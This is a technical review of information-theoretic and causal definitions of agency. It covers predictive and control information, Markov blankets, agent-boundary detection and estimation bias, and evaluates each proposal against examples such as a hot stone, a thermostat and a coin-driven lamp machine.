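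An experimenter changes how this small world works and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. Going left becomes the better choice if the cheese is usually on the left, or if the ice is so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. A mouse that switches to the left in both cases has adapted to the consequences of its actions.

Two further checks show what the mouse is adapting for. In the first, the experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese. In the second, the experimenter removes all effects of the mouse's choice. If its choice still changed whenever the cheese moved, it would be reacting to the cheese without trying to get it. The procedure can therefore identify the mouse's goal without anyone specifying it in advance.

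All three of the test's doubtful cases fail Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent. The drummer would go on drumming if the drum made no sound. The stone's surface would stay warmer in a better insulated tent, because warm air cools it less, but it would lose heat by the same rule. Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat themselves. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on in a cold room, so it isn't an agent on its own. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

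*Discovering Agents* treats computer programs the same way. A program that has learned by trial and error and then stopped learning generally isn't an agent by the paper's definition, although the training process is. The paper presents this as an insight, because simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. A commenter on the paper's online summary replied that most people think of agents as physical objects and may find it strange to include a process of creation.

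The same reader raised a more serious problem, that there is no clear line between a system's policy and the circumstances it applies to. Suppose a robot's fixed program makes it try two levers each morning and spend the rest of the day using whichever one works. If somebody swaps the levers overnight, the robot uses a different one the next day. It has adapted if we count its choice of lever as its policy, but not if we count the whole program.

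The assumptions behind the mathematical guarantees are also hard to satisfy in practice. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies exactly the right decisions and goals if, among other things, every agent responds optimally to every change and the experimenter can alter how each variable depends on the others. An animal that learns slowly or is easily distracted would violate the first assumption. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure can still find decisions, but it may also mistake other variables for decisions.

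Even so, adaptation is probably the most useful addition to the two scores, because it compares what a system does in different worlds, while both scores describe the system in one unchanging world. An investigator could still measure adaptation in bits. For example, she could toss a coin to decide whether a switch will heat or cool a room, allow time for learning, and measure how much the result of the toss reveals about whether the switch is on when the room is cold. A thermostat would score 0, and a person who wanted to be comfortable would score close to 1.

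### Needing information to survive

Adaptation shows that consequences matter to a system, but not why they matter. One answer is that some systems will stop existing if they make mistakes. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) defines semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that it needs to maintain its own existence. To measure this need, an investigator scrambles the connection between the system and its surroundings and checks whether the system stops existing sooner.

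Suppose a simulated forager uses a sensor to find food, and an experimenter adds more and more noise to the sensor. If a little noise doesn't shorten the forager's life but a lot of noise does, the sensor was originally supplying more information than the forager needed to stay alive. A score in bits wouldn't show how much of that information was necessary.

The hot stone fails this test because it would last just as long if its temperature were unrelated to the weather. The toy drummer fails because it has no information to scramble. The thermostat uses information to control the room, but it also fails because it would last just as long with a broken sensor.

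Some simple machines meet this condition. A steam boiler with a safety valve needs information about its fire, because it would eventually burst if the valve opened at random moments instead of when the pressure was high. The condition can also exclude an obvious agent. A patient on life support may be able to answer questions by blinking, but the machines and nurses will keep her alive whatever she knows. Survival explains why information matters to a bacterium better than why it matters to a chess player.

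### Being best described by a goal

A chess player's moves make more sense as attempts to win than as attempts to stay alive. *Agents and Devices* makes this kind of explanation the basis of its definition. A device is a system that we describe by listing which output follows each input, and an agent is one that we describe by the function it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone:

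P(agent | behaviour) / P(device | behaviour) = [P(behaviour | agent) × P(agent)] / [P(behaviour | device) × P(device)].

The paper illustrates the method with an object moving around a grid. Suppose a dot on a grid of 64 cells moves six steps east. A device that picks one of four directions at random at each step would do this with probability (¼)⁶, or 1 in 4,096. An agent that takes a shortest route to a goal cell, with every cell equally likely to be the goal, would do it with probability at least 1 in 64. If we considered the two equally likely beforehand, the agent would now be at least 64 times as likely as the device.

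But a device that picks a direction once and keeps to it would move east with probability ¼, so adding it to the list reverses the verdict. If the dot then went round a wall and continued towards the same cell, the verdict would change again, because a device that never turns couldn't do that. The verdict depends on which devices the investigator has thought of and how likely each one seemed at the start.

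The toy drummer and the hot stone are easy to classify, because a short list of beats and a simple law of cooling describe them better than any goal. Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to the method. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already so short that naming a goal can't shorten it. The method also uses only what a system actually does, so it may classify the rock that blocks the pipe as an agent. The second objection also applies to the two scores, unless an experimenter intervenes.

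Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look inside the system as well. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't see the full state of the world and has to infer it from observations. A system can be interpreted as solving such a problem if it meets two conditions:

1. An observer can assign a belief about the hidden state to each of the system's internal states, in such a way that the beliefs change as Bayes' theorem requires when new observations come in.
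2. Given these beliefs, the system always takes the best possible action.

The first condition prevents an observer from assigning beliefs arbitrarily. For instance, if the system's internal state doesn't change when evidence arrives, its belief can't change either. The living-room thermostat could probably meet both conditions for a suitable problem, such as keeping the room between 18 and 20 degrees with as little switching as possible.

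The hot stone can meet these conditions too if the observer is allowed to choose a trivial problem. If the hidden world has only one possible state, the stone always has the correct belief about it, and if every outcome is worth the same, everything the stone does is optimal. Rewards of zero raised the same difficulty. Some rule has to exclude such problems before the interpretation can show anything about agency.

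A more recent paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), interprets only a system's outward behaviour. This makes its method easier to apply to a system whose internal states can't be inspected. It also means that two programs that always behave identically must get the same verdict, even if one looks up every answer in a huge table and the other works the answers out.

### Regulation that a system generates for itself

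Horibe and Suzuki object that an observer's description, however good, doesn't show whether the system itself is organised around a goal. They propose two conditions that depend on how the system works and how it came to work that way.

The first is a loop between a system's small details and its overall state. The system compresses many details into a few variables, and these variables in turn limit what the details can do. They call the first step internal coarse-graining and the second downward causation. For example, when the bacterium *E. coli* warms up, it suppresses the genes it uses for respiration, in anticipation of a loss of oxygen. Temperature thus stands in for a complicated change in the bacterium's surroundings and affects the chemistry inside the cell.

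The second condition is that the system must generate its own constraints instead of getting them from a designer. Horibe and Suzuki apply both conditions to a range of systems:

| System | Compresses details into a few variables | Those variables constrain the details | Generates its own constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | No | No | No |
| Watt governor, which regulates an engine's speed | No | Yes | No |
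| Large language model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hot stone is in the same category as the rolling stone. The toy drummer and the thermostat fail at least the last condition because somebody designed them. Humans have the most agency, while bacteria have what Horibe and Suzuki call minimal agency.

An advantage of this account is that a system can fail and still be an agent. A system that anticipates one state and ends up in another can use the difference to correct itself. Horibe and Suzuki argue that a person with an anxiety disorder, who keeps expecting threats that don't arrive, is still regulating, though badly. A stone anticipates nothing, so it can't fail in this way. Neither score distinguishes regulating badly from not regulating at all.

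The second condition is harder to defend. Suppose a laboratory assembled an exact copy of a bacterium, molecule by molecule. The copy would behave just like the original, but it would have a designer. Either design doesn't rule out agency, or two identical objects can differ in agency, and no recording of the copy's behaviour could settle which is true.

The evidence about bacteria also leaves some doubt about whether the single cell or the population adapts. When experimenters reversed the usual relationship between temperature and oxygen, *E. coli* evolved a weaker response over generations, which is evidence about an evolving population more than about a single cell. Kenton and colleagues would presumably treat evolution as the bacterium's creation process, just as they treat engineers as part of the thermostat's. Horibe and Suzuki credit the bacterium with what evolution produced, but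 not the thermostat with what its engineers produced. They also acknowledge that the available information measures evaluate a system from outside, and they report no measurements of their own.

### Whether agency comes in degrees

All these conditions assume that a stone should fail completely. A defender of the two-score test could reply that agency comes in degrees, so a thermostat has a little, a bacterium has more and a person has a lot. On this view, the toy drummer's positive score is acceptable because it indicates only a very small amount of agency.

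*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the idea that agency comes in degrees, within computing, to Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one in 1995. The weak notion requires a system to be autonomous, interact with other agents, respond to its surroundings and take the initiative. The stronger one adds human-like properties such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Horibe and Suzuki also describe a spectrum, and the reader who criticised *Discovering Agents* thought agency was more of a gradient than a yes-or-no property.

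Treating agency as a matter of degree avoids having to decide exactly where it begins, which is an advantage with thermostats. But the test then no longer separates agents from everything else, which was its original purpose. Any threshold is a practical choice, like the minimum driving age.

A bigger problem for the reply is that degrees of agency can explain why a stone scores slightly above zero, but not why it scores higher than something that seems more like an agent. The hot stone has 1.2 bits on each measure. The toy drummer has only 1 bit on each, and so does the perfect camera stabiliser, even when an experimenter sets its action. Better contact between the stone's core and surface would raise the stone's predictive information further, but nobody would think this made it more of an agent.

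Someone who thinks agency comes in degrees therefore needs a different scale, and the proposed conditions suggest several that rank the same systems differently. A bacterium ranks above a chess program by how much of its information it needs to survive, since the chess program needs none, but the chess program ranks higher by how easily a goal explains its behaviour. Wooldridge and Jennings's weak and strong notions of agency don't settle which scale to use, because the strong notion adds new properties instead of requiring more of the same ones. To explain why a stabiliser should rank above a hot stone, a defender of the test would have to appeal to something like the stabiliser's purpose or its designers' willingness to change it, which neither the predictive nor the control score measures.

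## Where the boundary is drawn and who draws it

The hot stone, the toy drummer and the camera stabiliser came with their parts labelled as internal states, actions or surroundings. An investigator with unlabelled columns of numbers has to assign those labels, and moving one variable across the boundary can change both scores.

### One machine, three boundaries

Suppose a box reads a random bit from an old tape at the moment it acts, and switches its output on for a 1 and off for a 0. A lamp matches the box's previous output with probability 0.9. A moth is at the lamp with probability 0.8 one step after the lamp was on, and 0.2 one step after it was off. All the scores use a lag of one step.

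| Inside | Action | Outside | Predictive information (bits) | Control information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape and box | Box's output | Lamp and moth | 1 | 0.531 |
| Box only | Box's output | Tape, lamp and moth | 0 | 0 |
| Tape, box and lamp | Lamp | Moth | 0.531 | 0.278 |

With the tape outside, nothing left in the box predicts the output. The control information also falls to 0, because the tape is now part of the present external state, and anyone who can read it already knows the action. In the last row, the lamp counts as the action. The tape predicts the lamp nine times in ten. The moth follows the lamp eight times in ten, which gives 1 − h(0.2) = 0.278 bits of control information.

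The machine is the same in every row, but it scores like a stone in the second row and is a candidate agent in the other two. Setting the output by hand would restore the 0.531 bits of control information in the second row, but the box would then look like a noise source.

Neither place for the tape is obviously wrong. Abel and colleagues cite a similar case from Nan Jiang, in which the boundary of a learning program can either include or exclude its pseudo-random number generator. Jiang showed that important results, such as which policy is best, can depend on where the boundary goes. Niels Bohr had earlier pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.

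### Letting a program draw the boundary

Zarncke's *Unsupervised agent discovery* is an attempt to find the boundary from the data alone. The program he published in December 2025 takes a table of recorded variables and works through five steps:

1. It discards variables that hardly ever change.
2. It sorts the rest into N clusters, putting variables together if they share a lot of mutual information.
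3. It tests whether each cluster has a Markov blanket, allowing a leak of up to ε bits.
4. If the tests fail, it lowers N and goes back to step 2.
5. It classifies the variables in each cluster as sensory, active or internal. Everything else is external to that cluster.

The condition in step 3 is

I(M_{t+1}; E_{t+1} | M_t, S_t, A_t) ≤ ε.

Given the cluster's present state, what happens inside next should reveal almost nothing about what happens outside next. The formula already includes S and A, so the program needs at least a provisional classification before step 5.

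Zarncke tested the program on simulated data, with several simple controllers in a shared environment. When the controllers shared resources or interacted in other ways, the program quickly merged them into one agent. Step 4 makes this likely, because lowering N makes the clusters larger. A single cluster that contains every variable always passes, since it has nothing outside to leak to. Zarncke concludes that the boundary of an effective agent will be wherever the agent can usefully turn inputs into outputs, and that it won't be perfectly tight.

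The program also counts several solar panels as one agent if they all respond to the sun in the same way. Zarncke found this counterintuitive at first but came to accept it. The two scores can't correct it, since ten panels that always do the same thing have no more action entropy together than one. Shading one panel would show that they are separate, but a recording in which no panel was shaded on its own contains no evidence of this.

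Variables that rarely change are another source of errors. A smoke alarm that rings on one day in a thousand has an entropy of only 0.011 bits per day, so it can share very little information with any other variable, even if everyone leaves the building when it rings. Zarncke redesigned his simulated controllers to avoid rare states, and suggests that a practical version should flag such variables instead of classifying them. Even simple controllers needed many samples.

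The five steps and the simulation are all that Zarncke had implemented. His measure of memory was only a proposal, as was a plan to infer each agent's goals from its behaviour. He also proposed testing whether agent X models agent Y by calculating how much an internal variable m of X reveals about Y's action:

I(m_{t−k}; A^Y_t | S^X_t, A^X_t, M^X_t∖{m})

The most ambitious proposal is an index of cooperation, κ = bpρ/c, where b is the benefit to X of each bit it learns about Y's action, c is the loss to Y from each bit it discloses, p is the chance that Y's cooperative act reaches X, and ρ is how closely related the two agents are, measured by their remaining mutual information. Cooperation should be worthwhile if κ is above 1. All of this depends on drawing the boundaries correctly, and Zarncke says the method can't yet find agents in real-world data. He worries particularly about language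 models, which can run on several computers at once and depend on human operators. An unrecorded common cause could make the program misplace the boundary around such a system. In 2026 he had a grant to develop the method, partly so that regulators could detect agents without relying on what their designers say.

### Agents that move and replace their parts

Zarncke's program keeps each variable on the same side of the boundary for the whole recording. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2016), in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, explain why this can't work for living things. Suppose a perfect simulation of the biosphere tracks every particle, and we list the particles that make up a bacterium. The bacterium has a metabolism, so if we follow those particles for long enough, we end up following its waste. If the simulation instead records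 what is present at each point in space, and we list the points the bacterium occupies, it eventually swims out of them.

A third difficulty, which they call counterfactual variation, arises when we run the simulation again from a different start. The bacterium may turn left instead of right, or may never exist, so a list of variables that was correct for one history is wrong for another. The test by Krakauer and colleagues can handle metabolism and movement because it selects the variables separately at each moment. But it selects them using averages over all histories, so the boundary is in the same place at a given moment in every history.

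Abram Demski's *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) presents a more general argument, due to Sam Eisenstat, that Markov blankets can't mark the boundaries of agents at all. In a causal diagram with a node for every small region of space at every moment, a Markov blanket is a fixed set of nodes, chosen without knowing what any of them contains. We can draw one around a stone that stays still, or around something that moves along a known path. But if a grasshopper jumps left or right depending on what it sees, no fixed set of nodes surrounds the grasshopper and nothing else in both cases. A diagram with a node for the grasshopper wherever it goes would avoid this problem, but we would have to identify the grasshopper before we could draw the diagram.

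Demski withdrew his endorsement after John Wentworth objected that a blanket can consist of any variables that make the inside and outside independent, not just a set of nodes. The temperature of the grasshopper's surface is such a variable, and it has a value wherever the grasshopper lands. Demski agreed that the argument had wrongly assumed a neat relationship between the blanket and a causal model.

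The objection defeats the claim that such a boundary is impossible, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. Wentworth himself thought the simplest version of the idea was missing something about where the agent is. Demski reported that Eisenstat was only somewhat satisfied, because abandoning the causal diagram may mean abandoning the distinction between inputs and outputs. Losing that distinction would be a serious problem for the two scores, since an experimenter who wants to set "the surface temperature" has to know which particles to heat. One commenter suggested building a simpler causal model on top of the detailed one, with rules that translate each intervention on the detailed model into one on the simpler model.

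Biehl and colleagues start from particular events instead of variables. A spatiotemporal pattern is a set of values at particular places and times, such as "a rock here at noon and a rock here at one minute past". For any way of dividing the pattern x into parts x₁, x₂ and so on, the evidence that it belongs together is

log₂ [ p(x) / (p(x₁) p(x₂) …) ].

If a rock is in a given spot with probability 0.01, and rocks practically never move within a minute, then the pattern of a rock being there at both the start and end of a minute has probability 0.01. Multiplying the probabilities of the two parts gives 0.0001, so the evidence is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A pattern counts as integrated if the evidence is positive for every way of dividing it. Biehl and colleagues expect a bacterium to hold together in space more strongly than a rock, because half a bacterium is very unusual, whereas half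 a rock is still a rock. They also expect patterns to follow a bacterium as its material changes, because the arrival of one molecule makes it more likely that another will leave.

They tried a simplified version on the Game of Life, a grid of on-or-off cells that update by fixed rules. The grid had 16 cells, the patterns lasted three steps, and they tested only the division into single cells. A blank pattern scored 4.9, and the highest-scoring pattern scored 85.4. In a history with a moving shape, they searched for the highest-scoring pattern that used 14 cells at each step. It scored 54.4, and the cells it used changed as the shape moved. When they shifted the starting arrangement down by one cell, the same cells scored only 39.8, but the cells one row lower scored 54.4 again.

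The second 54.4 is weak evidence, because the rules are the same everywhere on the grid and a shifted copy had to get the same score. Using fourteen of the sixteen cells also leaves only two for the surroundings. Biehl and colleagues call the results inconclusive about whether the measure tracks the structures that matter for agents, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out on bigger grids.

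Even a perfect method for finding patterns wouldn't be enough to calculate the two scores, because a pattern belongs to one history and mutual information is an average over many. An investigator would have to collect histories in which the same bacterium does different things, and would need a rule for identifying the same bacterium across them.

Another approach, Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead's Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection algorithm, lets the labels change over time. According to *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026), the algorithm labels each measured point as part of the object, the boundary or the surroundings. It fits a model in which the object and the surroundings can't influence each other directly, and chooses the labels that best explain the data.

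### Telling sensing from acting

An ordinary Markov blanket doesn't show which boundary variables are sensors and which are actions. Its definition stays the same if we swap the inside with the outside, or the sensors with the actions. The definition also relates variables only at a single moment, so it can't show which of them influences which.

*Causal blankets*, by Fernando Rosas and colleagues, fixes this by using the order of events. The investigator first divides the system into two parts, X and Y. Two possible pasts of X, x and x′, count as the same action if they always give the same forecast for Y:

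p(y_{t+1} | x, y) = p(y_{t+1} | x′, y) for every past y of Y and every next state y_{t+1}.

Applying the same rule to the pasts of Y and the forecasts for X gives the sensory variable. Together, the two variables form the causal blanket. This construction extends the rule that Biehl and Polani used for the thermostat from present states to whole histories. For example, if a heater takes several minutes to warm up, "on for ten minutes" and "on for one minute" count as different actions because they lead to different forecasts for the room.

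The method also solves the problem of the thermostat's counter, which an ordinary blanket doesn't screen off from outside conditions. A causal blanket only has to account for how the past influences what happens next, so the count can stay inside without appearing on the boundary.

Rosas and colleagues prove that every division into two parts has exactly one causal blanket, apart from relabelling. This is both a strength and a weakness when looking for agents, because the left and right halves of a stone have a causal blanket just as a thermostat and its room do. Swapping the two parts also swaps the labels, so the room's temperature becomes the room's action and the heater becomes its sensor. The method can therefore be used to identify the direction of influence across a boundary, but not which side is the agent.

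It does provide a measure of how badly a division suits the system:

mismatch = I(X_{t+1}; Y_{t+1} | all past states of X and Y)

Suppose a coin toss at each step sets one light in X and one in Y, so the two are always on or off together. The past doesn't help predict either light, so the causal blanket is empty. Yet the lights share 1 bit of information, which makes the mismatch 1 bit. An investigator could reject divisions with a high mismatch, but a high mismatch might only mean that the recording was too infrequent to show one part influencing the other. A low mismatch doesn't prove much either, since two stones on different continents have a mismatch of 0.

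### Leaks in each direction

Real boundaries aren't perfect, so it helps to know how much they leak and in which direction. Andrew Critch proposed two measures for this, which *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* explains for non-specialists. In the notation used here,

infiltration = I(M_{t+1}, A_{t+1}; E_t | M_t, A_t, S_t)

exfiltration = I(S_{t+1}, E_{t+1}; M_t | S_t, A_t, E_t).

Infiltration is information that gets in without passing through the sensory variables, as when a virus enters the body unnoticed. Exfiltration is information that gets out without passing through the actions, as would happen in mind-reading. Critch wanted a definition of boundaries that could help AI systems respect people's boundaries.

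High exfiltration, one of Critch's measures, may mean that the list of actions is incomplete, which the two scores can miss. Suppose a poker player gets a strong hand half the time and, when she does, blushes shortly afterwards, but she always bets the same amount. If the investigator records only her bets as actions and treats the blush as part of the outside world, her predictive information is 0 and her exfiltration is 1 bit. If the blush counts as an action, her exfiltration falls to 0 and her predictive information rises to 1 bit.

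The measures still leave some choices open. Critch combines the leaks at different times into one number, which can be an average or a maximum. If a boundary leaks 1 bit in one step out of a thousand, the average is 0.001 bits and the maximum is 1 bit. Someone also has to decide which histories of the world are possible and how likely each one is. In a simulated world that contains only a single drifting shape, many different boundaries leak very little because the shape never interacts with anything.

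Low leakage isn't always better. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a blanket exists with a number between 0 and 1 at each point in space. The number is 1 where the inside and outside are completely independent given the local blanket. The paper argues that a system can infer things about the outside and act on it only where the number is below 1.

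### Boundaries in a model and boundaries in the world

So far, this report has treated a Markov blanket as a property of a probabilistic model of the world. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues object that work on the free energy principle often treats it as a physical boundary. They call the property of a model a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed physical boundary a "Friston blanket". Pearl blankets are well established, but they are only tools for whoever uses the model. The claim that a Friston blanket marks where a mind or an organism ends needs further assumptions about the world. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the claim then rests mostly on those assumptions and doesn't follow from the mathematics alone.

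Their objection also applies to the two scores. The tape machine gets a different result for each model of the same equipment, and no formula in the test determines which model is right. An experiment can show what happens when someone changes the tape, but not whether the tape is part of the machine.

Some philosophers think we shouldn't expect a single, fixed boundary. Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, argues that the Markov property doesn't pick out a unique or stationary boundary, and welcomes this because it fits his view that minds can extend into bodies and tools. Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, argues that organisms, unlike machines, continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries. On that view, a model with a stable blanket leaves out something essential about life. Clark's view is easier to combine with the test, because an investigator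 can calculate and report scores for several boundaries.

### Whether agency depends on a frame

Abel and colleagues make a broader claim than any of these critics. They argue that a boundary is only one of four choices that determine whether something counts as an agent, and they call the four choices together a reference frame. Their argument takes a definition by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, which has four conditions, and maintains that each condition depends on an arbitrary choice:

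| Condition for agency | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|
| The system is separate from its surroundings | A boundary |
| It is the source of its own actions | The variables in the causal model |
| It has a goal | A principle for excluding trivial goals |
| It adapts its behaviour to what it experiences | Which changes in behaviour count |

For the second condition, they contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall falling over when a wrecking ball hits it. The bird, unlike the wall, seems to be the source of its movement. Kenton and colleagues' method could formalise this difference, but Kenton and colleagues say that its results depend on the variables in the model. The last condition raises the same problem as the robot that tries two levers each morning. The robot adapts if any change in its behaviour counts, but not if its program has to change.

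Abel and colleagues describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof for later. The conclusion is stronger than the examples support. Even if whether something meets each condition depends on the choice of frame, whether it meets all four might not. A stone could meet different conditions in different frames but never all four in the same frame, so it wouldn't be an agent in any of them. Two frames can also give different answers without being equally good. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that principles for choosing a frame need more work, and mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible criterion.

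The two scores can be calculated without choosing a goal, and they don't measure adaptation. Calculating them still requires a boundary and a list of variables, so at most half of the problem remains. A natural response is to calculate the scores for every possible boundary and keep the one that scores highest.

### Searching for the highest scores

Integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness, already uses this kind of search. It measures how much a system's effect on its own past and future states depends on its parts working together, and draws the boundary around whichever set of parts has the highest value (Aguilera and Di Paolo, 2018, *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit*). The result depends on how one treats everything outside the set. The standard theory replaces the outside with random noise, while Aguilera and Di Paolo let it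 run normally. They also found that, in some of their examples, how the value grew with the size of the system was more informative than the value itself.

For the tape machine, a search works fairly well. The smaller of the two scores is 0.531 with the tape and the box inside the boundary, 0 with only the box, and 0.278 with the lamp as well. The search would choose the tape and the box, as most people probably would.

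Adding irrelevant variables to the inside of the boundary, such as the state of the Moon, changes neither score, so we would need another rule to exclude them, like preferring the smallest boundary. The search would also merge two separate working boxes, because their raw scores add up. Dividing the scores by the entropy of the actions removes this bias toward merging, but one box and two boxes then tie, so the search can't determine how many agents there are.

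A search can also return something that nobody would call an agent, such as an optical fibre carrying a stream of data. The light already in the fibre predicts what will come out of the far end, and if an experimenter sets that output, the output determines what the receiver gets. Both scores can be very large in bits and close to 1 as fractions of the action's entropy, so a search of a whole city for the highest scores might well return a piece of cable. Any search that maximises a quantity that non-agents can also have runs the same risk.

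If each variable can be internal, external, sensory or active, 20 variables can be assigned in 4²⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) ways, even if no variable's role changes over time. Practical programs have to skip most of these assignments, so the boundaries they find depend partly on how they search. Zarncke's program, for example, starts with many clusters and merges them.

The search also takes the list of variables, the lag and the range of possible histories as given. If the list omits the tape, no boundary can include it. Investigators who search therefore choose a rule for finding a boundary instead of choosing the boundary itself. This is still an improvement, because they can state the rule in advance and apply it to every system the same way. Two investigators who use the same rule and data should then get the same answer, even if a third could reasonably use a different rule.

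Possati modifies Beck and Ramstead's algorithm so that it uses functional requirements to choose between boundaries that fit the data about equally well. A designer specifies what an object such as a cup has to do, and the program looks for a boundary that fits both the data and those requirements. The weaker the data, the more the requirements determine the result, and if the data contain no information about the boundary, the requirements alone determine it. This is reasonable for a cup, because the designer knows what it is for, but an investigator studying an unknown system would have to guess its purpose before drawing the boundary.

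## Estimating the scores, and what experiments have found

Once an investigator has chosen a boundary, a list of variables and a lag, they still have to estimate the scores from a recording. The scores calculated so far used known probabilities, but a recording provides only counts, which can make unrelated variables look related.

### Information that isn't there

Suppose two people each toss a fair coin twice. The simplest way to estimate the mutual information between their results is to put the observed frequencies into the formula. A quarter of the time, each person gets one head and one tail. The two coins then either match both times or differ both times, so the estimate is 1 bit. Otherwise it is 0. The average estimate is 0.25 bits, although the true value is 0.

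These estimates are never negative, so the errors can't cancel out. In larger samples, the average false information between two unrelated variables is roughly

(|X| − 1)(|Y| − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits,

where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of values the variables can take, and N is the number of independent samples. If a noise source has 64 internal states and 8 actions, 1,000 samples will give it about (63 × 7)/(2 × 1,000 × 0.693) = 0.32 bits of predictive information, when it really has none. Reducing this error to 0.01 bits would take about 32,000 samples.

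The error can be larger for control information, because conditioning on the present external state divides the data into smaller groups. With 8 actions and 10 external states, any of which can follow any other, 1,000 samples give about (10 × 7 × 9)/(2 × 1,000 × 0.693) = 0.45 bits of false control information. A noise source that affects nothing would therefore appear to have both predictive and control information. A stone that never varies its action would still score exactly 0, so small samples mainly make it harder to tell noise from agents.

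The approximation fails when most combinations of values are rare. In the extreme case, the internal states are recorded in such detail that none occurs twice. Each state is then paired with exactly one action, so the estimated predictive information equals the full entropy of the actions. Recording more internal variables can therefore push the estimate to its maximum in any system, even if those variables are unrelated to the actions.

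### Baselines from shuffled data

One remedy is to shuffle the actions, so that they are no longer paired with the internal states recorded with them, and calculate the score again. Any information still measured is spurious. An investigator can repeat this a thousand times, subtract the average shuffled score from the original, and treat the original as evidence of real information only if it is higher than, say, 95% of the shuffled scores.

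This baseline is too low if values persist over time. Suppose two unrelated lamps switch to new random states at the same moments, every 100 steps. A recording of 1,000 steps contains only ten independent pairs of states, so the false information averages about 0.07 bits. Shuffling individual steps breaks up the long runs and gives a baseline of about 0.0007 bits, a hundred times too small.

It is usually better to shift one series by a random amount and move the part that runs off the end back to the beginning. Each series then keeps nearly all of its own pattern. This doesn't work for the toy drummer, because the wheel's position still determines the strikes after any shift, so the baseline is 1 bit, the same as the score. To remove the false match, an investigator would need to make many recordings that start at random positions and pair the wheel positions from each recording with the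 strikes from another.

A baseline for control information also has to preserve the relationship between the action and the present external state, so it can only swap actions between moments when the external state was the same. If an experimenter set the actions at random, a simpler method is to draw a new list of random actions in the same way and calculate how much information this unused list appears to give about what happened. This baseline is reliable even if the surroundings change slowly.

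### Estimates from neural networks

Counting doesn't work when the observations are images or web pages, because almost none of them occur twice, so researchers train neural networks to estimate the information instead. In InfoNCE, a common method, a network receives a state, an action and K possible futures. One of these futures actually followed, and the others come from elsewhere in the data. The better the network identifies the actual future, the higher the estimate. On average, the estimate is no higher than the true value.

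An estimate based on picking one future out of K can't exceed log₂ K bits, so 256 candidates give at most 8 bits, even if the true value is 80. The estimate is a lower limit only on fresh data, because a network that has memorised its training examples can seem to find information where there is none. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem. A network trained to identify which skill a simulated robot was using relied too heavily on the state in which the skill had started. Giving the network the current state instead improved results in the paper's continuous-movement tasks.

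Control information is estimated from how well the state and action together predict the future, and how well the state alone does. Song and colleagues subtract the second estimate from the first to estimate the effective empowerment of language-model agents, which is their control information averaged over lags. Both estimates are lower limits, but their difference isn't, so the result can be too high or too low. It can even be negative, which the true value can't be. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* avoids the subtraction by using only the upper limit on control information, the entropy of the action.

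### Does a shared fraction of one third show agency?

Hafez and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Semarx Research, set three conditions for agency. In their formulas, S is the system's current observation, A is its action and S′ is its next observation.

| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| Choice: the observation leaves the action partly open | H(A\|S) > 0 |
| Effect: the action adds information about the next observation | I(A;S′\|S) > 0 |
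| Predictive asymmetry: predicting forwards and backwards leaves different uncertainties | H(S′\|S,A) − H(S,A\|S′) ≠ 0 |

The effect condition is control information with observations in place of external states. The asymmetry condition adds very little, because the difference simplifies to H(S′) − H(S,A). If the system's statistics stay the same over time, S and S′ have equal entropy, and the difference becomes −H(A|S), which is the negative of choice.

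A noise source can meet all three conditions. With a sensor on its lamp, the coin-flipping box has 1 bit of choice, 0.531 bits of effect and an asymmetry of −1. Hafez and colleagues say that language models have choice because they pick their words partly at random. By this standard, a model set to always pick the most probable next word would not count as an agent.

*The Informational Cost of Agency* (Hafez, Reid and Nazeri, 2026) mainly measures bi-predictability, the fraction of the total entropy that is shared between what comes before and what comes after. The highest possible value is 0.5. In simulations of 600 double pendulums, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another, the average was about 0.48. For 21 programs trained to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, the average was 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri attribute the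 lower figure to actions that depend on observations.

But the two figures have different denominators:

pendulum: I(S;S′) / [H(S) + H(S′)]

controller: I(S,A;S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

Neither numerator can exceed H(S′), so if S and S′ have the same entropy H, the highest possible fraction is H/(2H + H(A)). This limit is 1/2 with no action and 1/3 when the action has as much entropy as the observation. It is the same whether the action depends on the observation or is completely random.

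Suppose an investigator rolls dice beside a pendulum and records the results as the pendulum's actions. If the dice have the same entropy H as the pendulum's state, the shared information stays at 0.96H, the denominator rises from 2H to 3H, and the fraction falls from 0.48 to 0.32. This is almost exactly the HalfCheetah result, even though the dice don't make the pendulum an agent. Adding the action entropy H(A) to the denominator could therefore explain the whole gap. Running HalfCheetah with random actions would help check this, but neither paper reports doing so.

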